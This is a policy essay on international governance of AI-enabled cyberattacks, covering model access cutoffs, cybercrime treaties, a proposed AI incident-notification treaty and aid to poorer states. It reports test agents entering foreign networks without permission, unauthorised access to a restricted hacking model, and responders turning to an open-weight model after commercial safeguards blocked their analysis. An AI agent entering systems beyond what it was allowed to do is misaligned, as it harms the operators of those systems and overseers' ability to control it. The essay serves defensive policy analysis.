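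The order covered foreigners living legally in the United States as well as those abroad. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies that used the models through other firms' cloud platforms lost access at the same time. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos, the more specialised model, without a licence. Foreign customers got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

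Before this, the United States had restricted exports of chips and, in January 2025, briefly adopted a rule on model weights, but it had never enforced export controls against the use of a running model. This time it published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

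Fable was unavailable abroad for 19 days. The harm from such an outage depends on how much a country relies on the model, and it is greatest for the countries that gain most from it. Suppose A and C had both used the model to prepare and test all their repairs, and both stopped work for those 19 days. C, which halves its backlog every 120 days, would then have 12% more systems open at any later date than without the interruption. A, which halves its backlog every 30 days, would have 55% more.

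### Access rules by December

By November Anthropic was offering two versions of its best model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against hacking, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In December Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

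The government's role is less visible. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval over who may use their most advanced systems. According to Constantin, Axios compared the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that the companies had committed in a "White House Accord" to act in the best interest of "the American people and the world". A hospital in C that applies for Mythos therefore has to satisfy Anthropic and may also need approval from American officials whose criteria it can't read.

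### What a head start is worth

Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in the pump controller that A and C both use. The manufacturer gives the repair to A's utilities immediately and to everyone else 60 days later, on the day attacks begin. By the formula for repair speed, 25% of A's controllers are still vulnerable that day, compared with all of C's.

If C had received the repair at the same time as A, 71% of its controllers would still be open. C would need 240 days' notice to get down to 25%, and a secret of this kind is unlikely to last that long. Funding engineers works as well as giving more notice. If C could halve its backlog every 60 days instead of every 120, only half its controllers would be open after 60 days, the same result as doubling the notice.

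Telling C is risky because every extra recipient may leak. Suppose each country has 1,000 of these controllers, and a leak would let attackers strike on the first day, when all 2,000 are open. If the manufacturer tells only A, with a 5% chance of a leak, the expected number open when attacks begin is about 1,290. If it tells both countries and nothing leaks, the number is about 960. Telling both is therefore better overall unless it raises the chance of a leak above 32%.

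A's government would weigh this differently. If it counts only its own controllers, telling C brings no benefit and any added risk of a leak is a loss, so it would keep the secret even when sharing would protect far more people. Remembering that NotPetya harmed American companies through their offices in Ukraine should make it a little more willing to share, but not enough to rely on. This is the best reason not to leave the order of warnings entirely to the home state.

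### Leaks and misuse of the model itself

A leaked flaw is much less useful to attackers once people install the fix, but someone with unauthorised access to a model like Mythos can keep finding new flaws until the developer notices. At least one group gained such access through a supplier in the spring, when there were only about 50 partners. In June Anthropic admitted that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level hacking ability to the public. Such safeguards are hard to build because finding a flaw to fix it looks much the same as finding one to exploit it.

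The drawbacks of holding the model back grow with time, and the earliest date by which Anthropic expected many other developers to catch up has now arrived. A restriction is worth having only if defenders use the time it gives them. If 200 partners each matched the first partners' rate of about 200 serious flaws in two months, they would find 40,000 in the next two. People would have to check each flaw, write a repair and install it. Anthropic regards that work as the bottleneck and plans to shift its support from finding flaws to getting repairs into use.

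This suggests giving the results to many organisations and the model to fewer. A developer or a national cyber agency could scan the software that C's utility runs and send the findings to the manufacturers, without giving C's staff a tool for attacking anyone. Anthropic also plans to let many more verified organisations use Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks. Someone who steals an account limited in this way can do less damage with it, and limited access is easier to monitor than general access.

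### Guaranteed access, or control by the home state?

Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August 2026 that countries without frontier developers should negotiate for continued access to models as they do for secure supplies of energy. They want the United States and China to publish their criteria for cutting off access, consult allies in advance, make exceptions for them and offer remedies. They also want developers to set up schemes that keep access open for allied countries' cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams, even when everyone else loses it.

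They don't expect such promises to be enough. A government should also have at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and an open-weight model stored on its own computers, with enough processing power to run it. It should regularly practise switching over. Kimi K3's developer recommends running that model on at least 64 specialised processors, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national facility at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

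The history of satellite navigation supports their caution. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe, despite decades of alliance, built its own system, Galileo, at great expense. A guarantee of access to a model would face the same doubts. A similar order could follow even if the June one was a mistake, and even though the government reversed most of it within three weeks. The authors observe that "instruments, once demonstrated, tend to be reused", and the NSA's plans in December support this.

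The case for letting the home state decide is serious. Its intelligence services may know that an energy company in C is a front for hackers, which Anthropic's vetting would probably miss. Its ministers, unlike a company's directors, answer to voters rather than shareholders. If international law makes A responsible for failing to act on a known danger, A needs the power to stop a developer from supplying a dangerous customer.

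Those arguments justify a veto over particular recipients, but not excluding people by nationality, which cuts off defenders more reliably than criminals. A could keep the veto but publish the grounds for using it, decide within a fixed number of days, and let vetted defenders keep their access unless it has evidence against them. A would lose little by doing this. It could still keep a reason secret as long as someone independent could check it.

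### Poorer states

Guarantees negotiated between allies would leave out most of the countries that repair slowest. The Netherlands can bargain with the fact that the world's most advanced chip factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, but country C may have nothing comparable to offer. If 20 such countries shared a $60 million computing facility, each would pay $3 million, but they would still have to find people to run it.

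Woodward and Rogoyski think that a country with little money almost certainly gets more protection today from basic security than from training its own model. For C, that might mean an inventory of its controllers, new passwords, and a few more engineers. Developers and manufacturers can help in ways that don't depend on expertise C lacks. They could notify a regional cyber agency that serves several small countries, write instructions for non-specialists, and offer a way to protect equipment that is too old to repair. C should get this help at the same time as A, and those who are slow to make repairs should get the longest notice that secrecy allows.

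The known leaks and thefts have involved large, well-funded organisations, including the NSA, so poverty is not a good reason to suspect a country of leaking. A small cyber agency may well have weaker security, but a sender can reduce the risk by sharing only the affected product's name and the protective steps, which are usually all a utility needs.

### Rivals

Anthropic does not offer its services in China or Russia, but both countries can get some benefits without the company's permission. When a Glasswing partner repairs the Linux kernel, hospitals in Shanghai and Moscow can install the new version on the same day as hospitals in Boston. Nobody could withhold the repair from them without withholding it from everyone else who uses free software.

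Both sides have reason to be cautious about sharing details of unrepaired flaws. American companies can hardly send details of a flaw to China when a government ministry there would have them within 48 hours. But if the NSA is the first to see what American models find, Chinese researchers will have less reason to tell American manufacturers about flaws like the one in Log4j. Each government would end up with its own stock of undisclosed flaws in software that waterworks in both countries use.

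A rival state's hackers will study software patches to find ways to attack anyone who has not installed them, as criminals everywhere do. Withholding patches from that state would not prevent this, because its hackers could get copies in any other country.

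## What can states arrange together before and after an incident?

If C's officials wait until the pumps stop to find out whom to call in A, the criminals gain hours. States can make these arrangements in advance. They have done so in some detail for police work, but for warnings they have mostly just exchanged contact details. No worldwide treaty specifically requires a government to tell another state that an AI model from its territory has got into that state's infrastructure.

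### Evidence for the police

The main treaty in force is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. Each party must make it a crime to intentionally break into a computer or seriously hinder its operation, and must help other parties' investigations "to the widest extent possible". Each also keeps a contact point available at all hours. The Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June. The United States, Japan and most of Europe belong, but China and Russia have never joined.

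The United Nations adopted a broader treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. It takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported on 4 December that 96 had signed but only three had ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have signed, as have Britain and France, but the United States has not. Russia, which first proposed the treaty, planned to send it to parliament by the end of 2026 and attach reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. The UN's convention on organised crime also needed 40 ratifications and took effect less than three years after it opened for signature. At that pace, the cybercrime convention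 would take effect in the summer of 2028.

### Would these treaties help C?

If A, B and C all belonged to one of the treaties, B would have to treat the gang's attack as a crime. If B refused to extradite gang members because they were its citizens, it would also have to be able to prosecute them itself.

A would have to be able to order the developer to preserve its records. Under the UN treaty (Council of the European Union, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, 2025), such an order can last up to 90 days, and a country may allow renewals. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days and C's prosecutors need 45 days to prepare a formal request, the logs will survive only if C's contact point has already asked A's to have them preserved. The treaty also requires contact points to help provide data that could avert an emergency, meaning a significant and imminent risk to someone's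 life or safety, which would probably include a hospital without water.

A could still refuse to hand over the logs if it thought doing so would harm its security or other essential interests, but it would have to give reasons. Ordinary requests are also slow. A 2014 review by the Budapest Convention's committee found that replies commonly took six to 24 months. A newer protocol would let police in one member country ask a company in another directly for a customer's details, but it needs five ratifications to take effect and had four in June 2026. The gang's details would include false names, but perhaps also a real payment card.

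Both treaties are about catching criminals, which limits their use in an emergency. A must help C's police collect evidence, but neither treaty requires A to close the gang's accounts or warn C's engineers. A's police may send C information without being asked, but they don't have to.

The treaties would help even less after an accident during a test. They require countries to punish break-ins only when they are intentional, and to hold companies liable only for taking part in such offences. The UN treaty also lets A refuse assistance if the conduct is not a crime in A. C might therefore not get the logs if A's prosecutors decided that nobody at the developer had meant its agent to enter C's network.

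Both treaties also cover programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the person distributing them intends them to be used for crime. A general-purpose model doesn't fit that description. ARTEX is closer to fitting it, but its author could say he published it for authorised security testing, which both treaties exempt.

The thefts carried out with ARTEX in South Korea show the gaps in treaty membership. South Korea had been invited to join the Budapest Convention but had not joined by June 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database listed no South Korean signature on the UN treaty at the end of September. So South Korean police who wanted evidence from the tool's author in China could use neither treaty and would have to rely on an older agreement between the two countries.

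Some governments already want to extend the UN treaty, and they will meet in January 2027 to discuss a protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) point out in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that the treaty already applies to crimes committed with AI, because it doesn't depend on the technology used. China has proposed that companies providing technical support, advertising or payment services could be liable if they should have known that criminals were using them. The existing offences would not cover a developer that left three weeks of alerts unanswered, but this wording might. However, China would also make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia's draft covers "extremism" and historical content. C would get a rule on careless developers as part of a package that governments could use against their critics. The EU,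 Britain and New Zealand want proof of a gap before anyone adds new offences. That seems safer, since a country that wants to punish careless testing can do so in its own law.

### Getting a warning through

Most countries have a national team that responds to cyberattacks, and these teams exchange technical details every day. Within an hour, C's team could send A's team the internet addresses the attackers were using, without involving a court or an ambassador. The exchange depends on trust and habit, because A's team usually has no duty to reply, and a small country's team may not know anyone on A's team.

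Since May 2024, the United Nations has run a directory in which each participating government lists a diplomat and a technical expert whom other governments can contact about a serious incident. More than a hundred governments have joined, and the UN sends test messages to check that the contacts answer. Joining is voluntary, and members don't promise to do anything in particular when a message arrives. The directory lists only governments, so if A's contact doesn't know whom to call at the developer outside working hours, C's message won't reach the developer. A could fix this by requiring every frontier developer to give the government a phone number that is always answered by someone with the authority to suspend an account.

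The United States and China announced their own channel for AI incidents at a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House as writing of "SI incidents" (short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI) and the Chinese government as writing of "AI incidents". In announcing the channel, neither government defined an incident or promised to report one. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but the summit produced no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

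A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. An AI incident may be easier to discuss, because a company or a gang is more likely to have caused it than either country's military. Even so, the hotline would not help C unless Washington or Beijing chose to pass on what it had learned.

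### Testing and talks

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, founded an international network of government AI institutes in November 2024. The institutes compare methods and run some tests jointly, including tests of AI agents' hacking skills. The British and American institutes, for example, assessed Kimi K3 together. But no member has to test a given model, publish the result or warn a country whose systems are at risk. China was not a founding member, even though its developers release many of the strongest open-weight models. Staff at the Partnership on AI have argued in Just Security that the network should expand. The network could also let non-members suggest what to test. Even if C has no AI institute, its engineers could tell the British institute which old controllers they use, and the institute could test whether a new model can break into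 them.

UN members discuss the security of computer networks in the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum that replaced an earlier working group in 2026. It deals with voluntary norms, international law and help for poorer countries. It works by consensus, so any government can block a decision, and its reports are not binding.

The UN's forum on AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, cannot impose duties either. The scientific panel set up alongside it may matter more. Its 40 experts assess the evidence on AI's risks and could produce the kind of authoritative account that the International Court of Justice relied on in its climate opinion. If the panel reported that certain models made attacks on waterworks much easier, a home state that ignored the report would find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care.

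The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for on 30 November 2026. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. The G20 can't make binding law, and so far the compact imposes no obligations. C should check whether the wording on disclosure includes a promise to tell the affected country about incidents, because a promise to tell only "the public" or "the relevant authorities" could leave C waiting for weeks.

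### The nuclear example

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear power station because of fallout from a reactor that had exploded at Chernobyl two days earlier. The Soviet government had not warned its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which took effect that October and now has around 130 parties.

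The duty to notify applies if an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could matter for another country's radiological safety. It covers accidents at private companies' plants as well as the government's own. The state must "forthwith" tell the countries that are or may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency, and must also tell the IAEA itself. Its first message must give the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. Later messages cover the cause, the amount released, the weather, measurements and protective steps. Every member keeps a contact point that is always available, and the IAEA runs regular exercises to test the system.

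Governments have seldom had to use the convention for a large accident. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Japan kept the IAEA informed, but South Korea complained the next month that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released slightly radioactive water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government sent a notice. The amounts were harmless in most of Europe, so Russia might also have argued that it had no duty to report.

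The convention seems to work well for governments willing to admit to an accident, because they know whom to tell and what to write. It has no penalty for those that aren't, and the main pressure on them is that their neighbours can measure the radiation.

### A draft for AI incidents

A similar treaty for AI might look like this.

| | Nuclear accidents | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | A developer's or government's own agent enters a foreign system without permission; or a developer finds that someone is using its model to attack critical infrastructure abroad |
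| Who notifies | The state responsible for the plant or activity | The home state, or the state whose public body ran the test |
| Who is told | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The affected state's contact point, and the operator directly if lives are at risk |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours for the developer to tell its government, and 24 more for the government to tell the affected state |
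| First message | Nature, time and place | Target, time, addresses used, what the agent did, how to block it |
| Later messages | Cause, size of release, weather, measurements | Relevant logs, what data left the system, how to clean it |

Under such a treaty, with two steps of 24 hours each, Australia's government would have known about the Medicare break-in by 14 August 2026, 27 days before OpenAI's email.

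The treaty would have helped the organisations that Anthropic's models entered in April much less, because Anthropic did not know about the intrusions for months. So home states would also have to require developers to monitor every test that could reach the internet and to search their logs when another country asks.

The treaty should also provide that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. Otherwise A's lawyers would want to approve each notice before it went to C's engineers.

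The threshold for sending notices needs to be set carefully because cyberattacks are far more common than nuclear accidents. Suppose five developers each discover 20 campaigns a year against critical infrastructure, each with targets in ten countries. That makes 1,000 notices a year, or ten per country if spread evenly over a hundred countries. A small cyber agency could handle ten. If the treaty also covered every suspicious scan and produced 50 times as many notices, the agency would get 500 and might stop reading them.

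### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear convention already makes states report accidents at private plants, so private ownership of AI developers is a smaller problem than it may seem. But governments know less about AI developers than about nuclear operators. A nuclear regulator licenses and inspects each reactor, while most governments have nobody who could read a developer's logs and notice an attack on another country. There are no such logs for open-weight models, so China could not have reported the use of a downloaded Chinese model in South Korea. For these models, a treaty could at most have the home state disclose the results of its pre-release tests.

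The origin of a cyberattack is also harder to establish than that of a radioactive release. In 2017, scientists used wind and isotope data to identify the Urals as the likely source of a release, but C's engineers would see only the last computer the attackers used. Two countries might each assume that the other should send the notice, and a country might not know that it was the home state. The treaty should therefore let a country send a provisional notice ("a model hosted here may have entered your network") and correct it later. Because origin is harder to establish, a government could also hide an incident more easily than the Soviet Union could hide Chernobyl. Concealment would still be risky, since the victim might discover the intrusion on its own, as Hugging Face did, and staff, outside investigators or a court case might later reveal when the company knew.

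Details of an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers, whereas nobody can use the location of a damaged reactor to damage others. The affected state needs to know which of its systems the AI agent entered and how to shut it out. It rarely needs to know how the agent got in, and the developer can send that information to the software's manufacturer under the usual rules of coordinated disclosure.

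Finally, the nuclear convention covers accidents, while many AI incidents are crimes and some are espionage. No government will report its own espionage, so members would immediately break a treaty that required it. The treaty should therefore exclude operations by intelligence services and armed forces, but still cover tests run by public bodies, such as the British institute's.

The United States would have reasons to sign, even though, as the leading AI state, it would have to send more notices than most countries. American institutions are also targets, and the FBI found mostly Chinese models on the attackers' ARTEX installations. If China joined, the United States would gain a right to be told about attacks through models hosted in China. It would give up little, because the treaty would not let anyone inspect a developer or delay a model. China could make the same calculation. Other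 members could check compliance only in part, by comparing the date on a notice with the victim's records and the findings of later investigations.

### A ban on autonomous attacks?

*Cyberwar's New Frontier*, published in Foreign Affairs in April 2026, proposes that the United States and China ban autonomous attacks on power, water, hospitals and nuclear sites. The list is well chosen because an attack on any of these targets could kill civilians.

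Whether an attack was "autonomous" would be very hard to check. C's engineers can see that the pumps have stopped, but not whether an officer approved the command. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a person approved one break-in within minutes. An army could comply with the ban by employing someone to press a button. A ban on attacking these sites by any means would be simpler, because the only remaining question would be who did it. That is often hard to answer, but governments already have ways to investigate it.

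Under a broader ban, both armies would have to give up the option of attacking power stations, which can be lawful targets in wartime. Neither is likely to do so. The ban would also have to cover preparation for attacks. American agencies have said since 2024 that Chinese state hackers have been hiding in American power, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this. A ban on attacks alone would let those hackers stay in the networks.

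Two other rivals, India and Pakistan, set a useful precedent in 1988 when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several military crises, so both know in advance which places are off limits. A cyber agreement could use similar lists that name the sites without describing their networks. But while a bombed reactor would be impossible to hide, an intrusion could go unnoticed for months.

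Cyber agreements between the United States and China have a mixed record. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The American security company FireEye counted far fewer break-ins by suspected Chinese groups the next year, but the decline began about a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have been the only cause. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

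The United States would lose little by ruling out attacks on hospitals and nuclear sites. Its August 2026 memorandum on private cyber operations already prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, as Just Security notes. But the memorandum might cause trouble because it treats a foreign criminal group as a permissible target unless intelligence officials can show that a government is behind it. If an American contractor attacked a network in China that turned out to belong to the state, Beijing might think the United States had broken its promise, even if Washington considered the attack police work.

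China's best reason to agree is that criminals with capable models threaten it too. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, describes this common interest in Hendrix's *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (2026). But in the same interview Vinh Nguyen, who worked on American-Chinese cyber discussions for more than a decade, expects the two governments to agree on little until a serious incident forces them to, citing low trust and unclear definitions. Events since then partly support Nguyen. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

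It would make sense for both governments to start with a short written promise never to attack hospitals or nuclear power stations through computer networks, with or without AI. Neither could fully verify that the other was keeping it. But if an AI agent strayed into a hospital's network, both governments would already have said they did not want this, and they would have a reason to use the new channel to say so quickly.

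### One form for incident reports

A developer that has a serious accident may have to report it to the European Union, California and, from January, New York, under different definitions and deadlines. Governments could agree on a single reporting form without first harmonizing their laws. The form should list every country in which the model entered a system, and whoever receives it should be required to forward the relevant part to each of those countries.

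Regulators could check this more easily than they can check most international promises. They could compare developers' forms with reports from attacked operators, and audit a sample of logs to see whether anyone had left a country off the list. If a developer had concealed five incidents in separate test runs, an audit of a random tenth of its runs would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one, and four such audits would have an 88% chance. The law would also have to require developers to keep their runs, because the audits work only if developers cannot delete them first.

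A leading AI state has a selfish reason to accept a common reporting form, since its companies would have less paperwork. The form doesn't need a central body, so it doesn't conflict with American officials' rejection of central international control of AI. Objections would more likely come from intelligence agencies that want to read a report before any foreigner does. A short, fixed delay for their review would be tolerable, but an unlimited one would defeat the purpose of sharing reports.

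### Help for countries with weak defences

A warning is of little use to C if its two engineers cannot act on it. The UN cybercrime treaty lists technical assistance for developing countries among its purposes, but it lets each government decide how much to provide. A stronger agreement could commit the states with frontier developers to fund a set number of engineers, or shared regional teams like those Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

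Donors and recipients could both check whether such help worked. If the money let C's engineers repair twice as fast, the average time a controller stayed open to attack would fall from 173 days to 87. If C agreed, outsiders could confirm part of the improvement by scanning internet-visible equipment for old software.

Aid of this kind competes with every other use of public money, and voters in A may not see why they should pay for C's pumps. One reason is that an attack on C could spread to A, as NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine. Attackers also use poorly defended computers in one country to attack others, so better defenses in C would make A a little safer.

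The Hugging Face break-in suggests that it is also worth paying for a regional team to keep an open-weight model ready for all its members. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked them because the evidence contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Hugging Face had computers powerful enough to run the model itself, but C's water utility has none and can't buy them in the middle of an attack. Keeping a model ready would give attackers nothing new, because they can download the same weights.
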